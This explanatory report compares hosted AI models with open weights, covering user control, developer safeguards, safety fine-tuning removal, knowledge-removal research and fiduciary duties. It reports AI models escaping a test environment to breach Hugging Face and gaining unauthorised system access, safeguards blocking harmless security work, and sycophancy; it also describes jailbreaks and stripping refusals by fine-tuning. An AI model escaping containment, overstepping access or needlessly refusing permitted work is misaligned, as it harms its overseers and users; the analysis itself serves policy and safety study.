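# User control and ownership of AI systems without open weights

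## What control do users lack when a developer keeps the weights?

Most people use the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models over the internet, through services such as ChatGPT or Claude. The company that trains a model, its developer, keeps it on computers it owns or rents, decides who may use it and for what, and can alter or retire it. Some developers instead publish their models for anyone to download. This gives users much more control but removes most of the developer's means of preventing misuse, such as filters, monitoring and account suspensions. Several arrangements fall between the two, and judging them requires knowing what control users of a hosted service lack.

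### Weights, and three ways to supply a model

Modern AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called its weight. During training, an algorithm feeds the network enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a set of files that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. When the finished model is used, a process called inference, a computer combines the user's input with the weights to calculate an answer.

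Users rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The company offering the product (the deployer) may not be the model's developer, in which case the user depends on both.

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. A closed model on a device runs on the user's phone or computer, but the developer encrypts or disguises the weights so that the user can run them but not read or change them. Anyone can download, run and retrain open weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

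*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model as both a tool and a piece of information. A hosted service lets people use the tool without giving them the information. This separation is harder to maintain when the model runs on the user's own device, because the user physically holds the machine and the developer cannot monitor what happens on it.

### Owning and controlling

A person who wants to "own" their AI might want any of five things. The first three are legal ownership of their inputs, of the outputs, and of their personal context, meaning the conversations, saved memories, files and inferences that an assistant holds about them. The fourth is a licence, which is legal permission to use a model on stated terms. The fifth is a copy of the weights.

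Owning your data, having permission to use a model and having a copy of its weights are separate things. Someone can own everything they typed into a chatbot and still lose access to the chatbot. Subscribers have permission to use a model without having a copy, and even people who download the weights may find that the licence restricts what they can lawfully do with them. Licences differ between developers. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) notes that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes its Kimi K3 model under its own licence, while Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard, permissive software licence.

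People can have control over something they do not own. A tenant with a five-year lease does not own the building, but the landlord cannot evict her next week. Most alternatives to publishing the weights similarly give users enforceable claims on a model that someone else holds.

### Seven powers that come with a copy

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy, stable access and unrestricted modification among the benefits of running a model oneself. In total, a copy of the weights gives the user seven powers.

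1. To keep using the same model. A file on the user's own disk stays as it is. The developer of a hosted model can change it without notice, or withdraw it, as users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 learned from its suspension in June 2026.

2. To leave a provider. If a company hosting open weights raises its prices or closes, the customer can run the identical model elsewhere. Leaving the provider of a closed model usually means giving up the model, and often the personal context as well.

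3. To keep data private. Prompts need never leave the user's machine. On a hosted service, the monitoring that catches misuse also exposes confidential material to the provider.

4. To escape or contest the provider's rules. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the job on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. A copy provides escape only. It gives the user no say in what the provider's rules should be.

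5. To change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, adapts a model to a task. Some developers offer it on hosted models too, within limits that they set. It can also strip out safety training, sometimes without the user intending it.

6. To verify what is running. A hosted interface can conceal filters, so that users mistake the filter's behaviour for the model's. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, cite researchers who abandoned a comparison of two OpenAI model families because they could not tell whether both had the same base model. Someone with the weights can check the file and study its internals, though the file is no record of the training data.

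7. To be free of a conflicted intermediary. A provider that earns money from advertisers, say, may profit from steering a user who thinks the advice is neutral. Running the model oneself removes the provider from the exchange. The developer's choices in training remain in the weights.

### What a download leaves out

Publishing a model's weights makes them available but doesn't by itself make them usable. Solaiman and colleagues divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skill) and utility (whether the model handles the user's languages, file types and length of input).

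The cost of chips alone can exclude people from running a model, even when its weights are open. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. They take up 810 gigabytes of memory at their original two bytes each, or 405 gigabytes when compressed to one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the compressed version needs at least eight chips, or about $200,000, and that the full version needs twelve, or about $300,000, to handle its longest inputs. Servers, electricity and staff are extra.

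Newer open models can be far larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 35 such chips on their own. Qwen3.8-27B has about a hundredth as many and would fit on one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that organisations in poorer countries can run only the smaller versions if they lack specialised chips. The same is true of nearly every private individual. Renting cloud machines avoids the upfront cost but makes privacy and continuity depend on a supplier again, though the user can replace that supplier.

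Users also cannot download the best models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind the closed frontier. In August 2026 the UK's AI safety institute measured a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A model that far behind is good enough for many purposes, but users who need the best current model cannot get a copy at any price.

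### The dispute of July 2026

Customer control became a political issue in the summer of 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24 Microsoft published an open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five companies and groups signed at launch, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI and Google joined within days, but Anthropic did not. Microsoft's final count, dated August 3, was more than 270 signatories.

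The signatories argued that open weights protect customers from depending on a single provider and from losing the knowledge they build up in its product. They said organisations could control their data, adapt models to their needs and run them wherever they liked. On safety, they argued that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that wide inspection helps people find weaknesses and build safeguards. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

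Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition "at least for some use cases" and give customers greater control. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years. He wanted mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question case by case with evidence.

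The two sides agree about customer control. Amodei's concession is the better evidence, because his company sells access to closed models and conceding the point goes against its commercial interest. Many signatories had an interest of their own. Axios noted, for example, that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Neither text offers measurements of safety. The Hugging Face episode shows that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but one case of log analysis provides little evidence about pathogens.

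The letter's "customer", moreover, is an organisation with infrastructure and engineers. It contains much less for a person with a phone and a subscription.

### The search for something in between

The idea of giving people controlled access to a model without publishing it predates this dispute. Shevlane named it structured access. The developer lets people interact with the model but limits how they may use it, and stops them from modifying or reproducing it to get around those limits. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or a programming interface. OpenAI sorted uses into those it allowed, those it forbade and those it would judge individually.

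He also showed why publishing only part of a model is a poor compromise. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found replacement code online could run the full chatbot, while the rest couldn't use it at all.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in developers. Shevlane replied with the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between freedoms and powers. Open release gives each user the freedom to do as they like with the technology, but no power over how others use it. Collective control therefore requires governance, through regulators or independent bodies that set the terms of access. The distinction is sound, and it explains why downloading a model lets users escape rules but not contest them. Until that governance exists, however, users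 of a hosted model lack both the freedom to do as they like with it and any power over how others use it.

Seger and colleagues divided the "democratisation" of AI into four aims: wider participation in development, wider use, wider distribution of profits, and wider influence over governance. They argued that open release helps most with development and least with governance. For models too dangerous to publish, they proposed other ways to pursue these aims, including vetted downloads for identified recipients, citizens' assemblies, and a controlling "golden share" in a developer, held by a trust whose governing committee represents the public. These measures would serve researchers, downstream developers and the public, but would do little for an individual who wants to keep last year's model or move her files to a competitor.

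The individual user is closer to the centre in Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*. Her complaint is that the same firms train the models, own the infrastructure and rewrite the rules, leaving users with "no exit and no voice". She proposes four promises:

- Tiering: the most dangerous capabilities would require proof of identity and location, much as driving requires a licence, while the rest stay open to everyone.
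- Privacy: operators would prove what software their machines run without being able to read what users do on them. Her example is Apple's Private Cloud Compute.
- Federation: local stewards, such as public libraries, would run AI systems under their own boards and connect them through open protocols. Each system would have a cap on its computing power and an expiry date that the board must vote to extend.
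- Portability: users could take their accumulated context to another provider, as they take a phone number to a new carrier.

Stanger accepts that tiering involves a tradeoff, since a powerful system cannot be open, anonymous and safe for everyone at once. She estimates that a founding network of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

She also writes that such practices already run at state scale in Taiwan, but this is true of only part of the plan. Her main Taiwanese example is from 2024, when the government convened 447 citizens to deliberate on deepfake investment scams and then took up their concerns in anti-fraud legislation. This is respectable evidence that ordinary people can help write rules for technology companies, but it doesn't test portable context or federated AI.

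Her promises would still give hosted users much of what they lack: a way to leave, private use, some means of verification, and a local board to complain to. But the promises would not let anyone keep a particular hosted model after its developer retires it, or retrain that model to behave differently. Stanger also does not specify whose weights the libraries would run. If they would run published weights, federation is a way of governing open models, and the strongest closed models remain under their developers' control.

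## Which safeguards against misuse depend on keeping the weights?

A developer that hosts its model can use seven safeguards against misuse. Some depend on access to users' prompts and the model's answers, some on accounts that tie requests to a customer, and others on control of the weights.

| Safeguard | What the developer needs | What remains after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The weights, so that nobody else can retrain them | Refusals that users can remove |
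| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | The traffic | Filters that each user can leave out |
| Monitoring across sessions and accounts | The traffic, stored for a time, and the accounts | Nothing |
| Identity checks and tiered access | The account | Nothing |
| Suspension of accounts | The account | Nothing |
| Updating or withdrawing the model | The weights, in every copy that runs | New versions, alongside the old copies |
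| Custody of the weights | The weights | Nothing |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and has described the model's safeguards in detail, which makes it a useful case. Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic itself.

### Trained refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so every copy has it. Users of a hosted model can attack it only with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the safeguards.

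Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place, so a short round of fine-tuning on examples of compliance can get the model to share that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo existing protections against tampering within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Such tampering is common, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) points to thousands of "uncensored" variants of open models on Hugging Face. Hundreds derive from gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing.

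### Classifiers and the safety margin

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks those that look harmful, so it needs access to them. Because it runs separately on the developer's servers, a user who gets past the model's refusals has not disabled it. Anthropic made this point to SecurityWeek when disputing a claimed bypass. People who run downloaded weights can leave the classifier out.

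Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on this one's answers. When a classifier fires, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the service tells the user. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in under 5% of sessions. It also restricted work to develop frontier language models, and estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic made that restriction visible only after criticism, and apologised.

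In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, where professionals attack a system to test its defences;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find;
- benign use, such as debugging.

Fable 5 is supposed to block the first two categories. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to catch a large part of the third, and accepts that they will catch some of the fourth. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. If a classifier makes a small mistake or a jailbreak shifts the boundary slightly, the request that gets through is likely to be harmless.

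Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, a security professional at IBM, as saying the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. These are individual complaints, but Anthropic itself had said that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

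Within three days of the launch, Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. Every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

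Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general.

Later changes loosened the safeguards. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules used to train the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. In September, Anthropic promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards, partly because the new model is allowed to look for vulnerabilities (*Made with Fable 5.1*).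 The developer of a hosted model can therefore largely choose how much harmless work a classifier blocks.

### Monitoring across sessions and accounts

Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. One jailbreaking method is to reword the same request hundreds of times until a version gets through. An espionage or extortion campaign may be spread across many sessions and accounts. To find these patterns, the developer has to store traffic for a while and know which accounts it came from.

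Anthropic therefore began keeping all prompts and outputs of Fable 5 for 30 days, even for organisations whose contracts had provided for no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that consumer plans did not change, because the company already retained their conversations. By default, no employee can read the stored data. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

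Many companies in regulated industries found these terms difficult. In September Anthropic announced an alternative, which *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes. The customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic, but send warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to see the data. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

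This gives users more control and shows that a developer can monitor traffic without keeping the logs. It works well when a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials, because the bank wants to know. But if the customer is the one misusing the system, the warning goes to the culprit.

The default retention period for Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, is still 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can temporarily use these models with no retention, although the classifiers still check their traffic. Neither the 30-day default nor the no-retention option is available to individual subscribers.

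### Identity checks and suspensions

A penetration tester and a criminal may type the same request. The only difference may be who is asking and with what authority, so the developer needs to know something about the account holder.

A developer that keeps the weights can offer a version with fewer safeguards only to people it has vetted. Anthropic does this by serving one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 is available to everyone. Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted, and went first to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. With version 5.1, Anthropic set out two programmes through which professionals can apply for access, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The life sciences programme relaxes only the biology safeguards. A developer could also vet people before giving them a copy of the weights, but it could not vet anyone they then passed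 the copy to.

These checks depend on what the provider knows. The June export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off every user because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

Suspending an account requires even less information, but a suspended user can open another. Anthropic says that operators of large distillation campaigns use thousands of fake accounts. With open weights, the developer has no account to suspend. A cloud company that rents out an open model can expel a customer, but the customer can then run the same model elsewhere.

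### Updates, withdrawal and custody

Every revision of Fable 5's safeguards reached all its users because those users all relied on copies that Anthropic controlled or had placed with cloud partners. That control also let the company withdraw the model in June.

Published weights have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Anyone can copy them and pass them on indefinitely. The developer can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it cannot delete the old one from their computers. People who want to exploit a flaw are the least likely to install the correction.

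Keeping the weights private prevents outsiders from retraining the model, and the other six safeguards depend on it. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's refusals and run it without classifiers, monitoring or an account.

Keeping the weights protects the file better than the model's abilities, because distillation can copy some of those abilities from the model's answers without anyone stealing the weights. To guard against this, Fable 5.1 stops new programming accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation while preserving the record of Claude's reasoning, since such edits are a known way to extract that reasoning.

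### Can any protection survive publication?

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. A model that never acquired the knowledge would be harder to misuse, even for someone with the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering the training data. A keyword search flagged documents containing at least two suspect biological terms. In one version, they discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. In another, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents during the last phase of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tested them on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

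The filtered models knew much less of this biology, with no observed loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, over ten times what the earlier methods withstood. The researchers concede that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The benchmark and data they used, which are only a harmless stand-in, cost more than $200,000 to make.

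A second weakness is that a filtered model can use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem, but no defence worked against fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little when an attacker can search for the information, because the attacker could read it directly. This argument is weaker for a more capable model, which could explain the documents and help apply them.

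Filtering training data also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general behaviour. For example, removing toxic text from the training data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic.

Moreover, filtering yields one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted to give virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from the public would have to train two. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get both from a single training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each layer of the network a large core and several small modules, one per sensitive subject. For an input x, the layer computes

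core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

where E₁ and E₂ are modules, and each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. When the training text concerns virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, while the core learns only part of the time (on half of the batches, in the main experiment). Most of the virology therefore accumulates in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights and keep for approved customers of its hosted service.

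The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each of the four subjects had its own module, which could be kept or deleted, so there were 16 possible versions of the model. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

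GRAM did better than filtering when only half the training text carried subject labels. Without the relevant module, the GRAM model predicted text on a removed subject as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through its training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model at 85%, because it had learned from the unlabelled sensitive text. The GRAM model still had some ability on the removed subject, but the researchers suspect that much of a small model's score on any subject comes from a general command of language. The effect of removal did grow as they scaled up from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

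The researchers simulated a small attack, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, one six-hundredth of the largest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they measured text prediction rather than success at real tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. Dario Amodei nevertheless cited the work in Anthropic's July statement as a promising way to make open models safer.

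Some dangerous abilities may be impossible to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge. Much of what a programmer needs to know to repair a security flaw would also help an attacker exploit it. Where a subject such as virology can be separated, removing it from a published model denies it to vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

Modular methods are also expensive to adopt if they require a new training run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. REX adds new experts and moves hazardous knowledge into them, so that the developer can remove them before release.

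Another paper from October 2026, *Pristine Models*, gives some reason for caution about such retrofits. It describes an image generator with a detachable module for unsafe concepts. Separating the concepts during the original training worked better than trying to remove them afterwards. The researchers conjecture that parts added to a finished network relearn some of the unsafe material as they adjust to that network. This result may not carry over to language models, so it does not refute REX. But REX needs testing against attacks at least as heavy as those in *Deep Ignorance*, because attackers have reversed many earlier attempts to remove knowledge after training.

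### Hosting is no guarantee

People also misuse hosted models. Anthropic reported "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" of AI models over several months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some involving stolen business credentials. Ubergizmo (2026), a gadget news site, reported that criminals gained unauthorised access to Mythos before its official release. This report is weak evidence for such a serious claim, and it concerns use of the model, not theft of the weights.

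In early tests of Fable 5's safeguards, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

Keeping the weights also does not stop a model from misbehaving while under its developer's control. In July 2026 OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

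Open models have a safety advantage too, because independent researchers can examine and stress-test them without permission. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, data and code so that others could do this. The evidence on Fable 5 is harder to check. For example, the report that US government testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic.

Keeping the weights lets a developer run the safeguards but doesn't ensure that it runs them well, so closed models are not inherently safe. The clearest advantage of hosting is the ability to respond after something has gone wrong. Anthropic had a new classifier ready 18 days after the June order and could apply it to every user. If the weights had been public, outsiders might have found the weakness sooner, but nobody could have fixed it in every copy. That difference seems decisive for abilities that could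 help someone cause mass casualties, but it matters much less for a model that can do little harm.

Any arrangement between hosting a model and publishing its weights should be judged by which of the seven safeguards it keeps and who operates them. The comparison should be with hosted services as they really work, including their failures and false alarms. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for instance, keeps all seven, but the customer holds the logs and decides what to do about a warning.

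## Can developers be legally bound to serve their users' interests?

Developer-side safeguards mainly protect other people from a model's users and do little to protect those users from the developer. A company can train its assistant to keep people talking, or have it favour a business partner's products, and users will rarely be able to tell.

Doctors, lawyers and trustees also hold power over people who cannot easily check their work. The law therefore treats them as fiduciaries, who must use that power in the interests of the patient, client or beneficiary. Some scholars and legislators want AI companies to owe their users a similar duty. The developer would keep the weights but lose some freedom to decide whose interests the model serves.

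### When fiduciary duties arise

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two justifications for fiduciary duties. The first is vulnerability. A patient entrusts her body to a doctor who knows far more than she does, and ordinary commercial rules protect her too little. The second is economic. A client and a financial adviser cannot write a contract that covers every future decision, and the client could not check most of those decisions anyway. A broad duty fills the gaps, and a court can review the adviser's conduct afterwards. The adviser gives up some profitable opportunities and charges more to make up for them. Loyalty therefore costs money, which someone else must provide if a free chatbot is to do without advertising.

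Some fiduciary duties come with a role, so a trustee owes them from the first day. Others depend on the facts of a relationship. A court may find that someone became a fiduciary by cultivating trust, claiming expertise and letting another person rely on his advice. "AI developer" is not an established fiduciary role, so a developer's duty would have to come from the facts of its relationship with users or from a new law.

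Benjamin Lange argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that AI developers are often in a position that makes them fiduciaries, who are bound to act in their users' interests. Developers control how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users cannot inspect any of this, and they rely on the assistant more as they tell it more. But employers also have power over their employees without being their fiduciaries, so Lange adds the condition that the developer must have undertaken, explicitly or implicitly, to act in the user's interest. He argues that a company does this when it designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned and to invite reliance.

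Three things indicate how strongly a company has undertaken to serve its users' interests: the assistant's purpose, how much it encourages users to disclose, and how long the company expects them to use it. A tool for a single session might not qualify, but a companion chatbot would, as would a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and filled with instructions and personal context.

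The implied undertaking is the step in the argument most open to dispute. A friendly tone may not imply any commitment, and the company can point to terms of service that make no such commitment. Lange replies that fiduciary law typically enforces undertakings even where a contract disavows them. A court would still have to accept that the design of a chat product amounts to an undertaking.

His framework may not cover open-weight models that people run themselves. Someone who downloads the weights avoids a provider with a conflict of interest, but she also loses the party that could have owed her a duty.

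### From platforms to AI assistants

The law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain first proposed something similar for digital platforms more than a decade ago. They wanted to treat platforms as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality. In 2019 Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen raised three main objections:

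- A platform's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the company lives on targeted advertising, shareholders profit from the conduct that loyalty to users would forbid.
- Regulators and courts would struggle to enforce such a broad standard across a platform's vast number of users.
- The reassuring word "fiduciary" might displace stronger measures, such as restrictions on the business model itself.

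*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, partly answers the first objection. In health care and finance, companies have duties to patients and clients as well as to shareholders, and the duties to patients and clients sometimes take priority. A statute could set the same order of priority for AI. A company whose revenue depended on disloyalty would still have to find another way to make money.

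Enforcement is a harder problem, as the same researchers acknowledge. When an assistant steers a user towards an affiliated company, she can't see it happening and usually loses little, so private lawsuits would catch few breaches. The third objection is a prediction about politics, and legislators could prevent the predicted outcome by passing both kinds of rule. Lange offers his framework as a complement to regulation and competition policy, and warns that developers might adopt his measures for show and leave the underlying conflict in place.

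The information-fiduciary proposal never took hold in law. William Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks it was wrong to target digital platforms. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation of power and a person made vulnerable by trust, and platforms lack all three. Companies now market AI products as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and so cultivate the trust that platforms lacked. Whether a fiduciary duty exists would depend on how a company markets and designs its product, how the product presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it.

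On this view, what a chatbot tells a user can create the duty, even if no employee planned it. The deployer would then owe the user loyalty, care and confidentiality within the role its product had taken on, though it would not become the user's doctor or lawyer. The deployer could not use standard terms of service to avoid these duties.

This is a good reason to treat an AI therapist differently from a social network, but it does not make the duty easier to enforce. An ad-funded assistant has the same conflict of interest as an ad-funded platform, and users' greater trust makes that conflict more dangerous.

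Marks believes courts can start applying these duties now, while Genasci Smith and colleagues think legislation is necessary. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, would require the user to have direct control over the agent's actions, but she lacks that control. The software cannot owe the duty either, because it is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages.

However, their objection concerns agency, which is one of the established roles, while Marks relies on the courts' power to recognise a fiduciary relationship from its facts. Judges would have to use that power one case at a time, and a company might not learn what duties it had until it lost a case. A statute would give companies and users more certainty.

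### What the four duties would require

Lange derives four duties from fiduciary law and proposes measures for each. Loyalty means serving the user's interests without placing the developer's or a third party's interests above them. Care means gathering the necessary information and making competent decisions. Good faith means using authority only for purposes that fit the relationship. Candour means telling users the facts they need to protect themselves.

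| Duty | Risk to the user | Measures Lange proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The assistant gives answers that keep her engaged instead of helping her | Separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour; independent review of training and testing; records of how the company reached its decisions; identifiable people who answer for them |
| Care | Harm builds up too gradually for her to notice | Monitoring across many users; thresholds that catch slow drift; written procedures for intervening; review by outsiders with no commercial tie |
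| Candour | The assistant implies commitments the company will not keep, or changes without warning | Only commitments the company can sustain; advance notice of changes, with reasons; access to past conversations, portable where possible; time to leave |
| Good faith | The company changes the assistant for reasons she never accepted | Internal review of major changes; stronger justification and optional settings when the company is acting on its own view of her good; a say for users where feasible; records of the reasons |

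The strictest rule concerns conflicts of interest. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict so that its own interest does not affect its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

Whether a developer has a conflict of interest with its users depends partly on the measures it uses to train its models. Training a model on evidence that it helped people creates no conflict, while using measures tied to retention or revenue creates a direct one. User satisfaction is an imperfect measure of users' interests, and relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows that the measure fails and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement.

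The four measures in the table under loyalty would neutralise a conflict without removing it. Lange thinks neutralising a conflict is harder in AI than in finance. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a regulator can compare the two. But a company may train a commercial assistant to increase engagement, he argues, which makes the commercial motive hard to separate from the advice. If engineers cannot separate them, his rule would require the company to stop optimising for engagement.

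That conclusion is severe, and it depends on whether the goal of retaining users shaped each company's model. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, can arise simply because human raters reward agreement, whatever the company's source of revenue. Outsiders would have to see a developer's training objectives to know whether retention also played a part, which is the best reason for Lange's records and independent reviews.

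Evidence for the duty of candour comes from Replika, an AI companion app. Lange cites research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues on an undisclosed update that changed how users' companions behaved. After the update, the share of posts about mental health in the relevant user community rose roughly fivefold. Forum posts do not establish how many people suffered lasting harm, but they show that an unannounced change can matter a great deal to users. Candour would have required Replika's developer to announce the change in advance and explain it, but not to keep the old version.

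The duty of good faith applies even when the company has no selfish motive. Suppose a developer decides that people are better off with an assistant that pushes back more often. It announces the change and goes ahead, though it expects engagement to fall. Lange still finds a breach if the change imposes the developer's view of the good life on people who signed up for something else, especially if it overrides settings they chose. The developer should at least consider making the new behaviour optional.

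### An example: a commission on the dearer flight

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday morning. Two flights leave at about the same time with the same baggage allowance. One costs $300 and earns the agent's provider nothing. The other costs $360 and earns the provider a 5% commission, or $18.

If the agent books the more expensive flight, the user loses $60 so that the provider can gain $18. Across a million such bookings, users would lose $60 million, but no single user would have lost enough to justify a lawsuit.

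A notice that the provider "may earn commission" would not help the user much. She would still not know that a cheaper flight existed, and the agent might book before she could compare prices.

Under Lange's rule, the provider would first try to eliminate the conflict. It could refuse commissions and charge users a flat fee, or it could pass each commission on to the user, which would bring the more expensive flight down to $342. The agent would then book the cheaper flight, at $300.

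If the provider kept the commission, it would have to neutralise the conflict of interest by hiding commissions from the software that ranks flights and keeping booking revenue out of the model's training. If it could not show that these measures worked, it would have to stop booking flights for commission.

An auditor could test the ranking by moving the commission to the $300 flight and leaving everything else unchanged. If the agent's choice changes, the commission is influencing it. This test would miss a preference for one airline learned in training, because that preference would persist whatever commission was displayed. The auditor would also have to swap the airlines' names, and preferably examine the training records.

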